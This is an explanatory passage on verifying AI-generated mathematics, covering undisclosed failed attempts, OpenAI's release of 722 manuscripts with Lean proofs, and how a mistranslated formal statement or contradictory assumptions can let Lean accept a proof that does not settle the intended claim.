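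Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each solved problem but did not disclose how many problems it had tried without success. Unreported failures would weaken an experimental result, since the success might be luck, but a valid proof remains valid however many attempts failed. The missing number matters only for estimating how often the model succeeds or what a solution costs when failures are included.

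In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. An expert still needs to check the argument if there is no Lean proof and, where there is one, whether the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim.

A small slip can make a formal statement very different from the claim it is meant to express. The twin prime conjecture, which is unproved, states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes the formal version as "for every number n, there are primes p and q larger than n that differ by at most 2". This allows p and q to be the same prime, so the statement follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the conjecture would remain open. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any statement can be proved from them.

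Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* lists the translation into formal language among the things experts still have to validate. Checking the translation is much less work than checking the whole argument. For the August results, a mathematician can let Lean check the individual steps of a 249-page manuscript and concentrate on ten formal statements, the definitions they use and any extra axioms.
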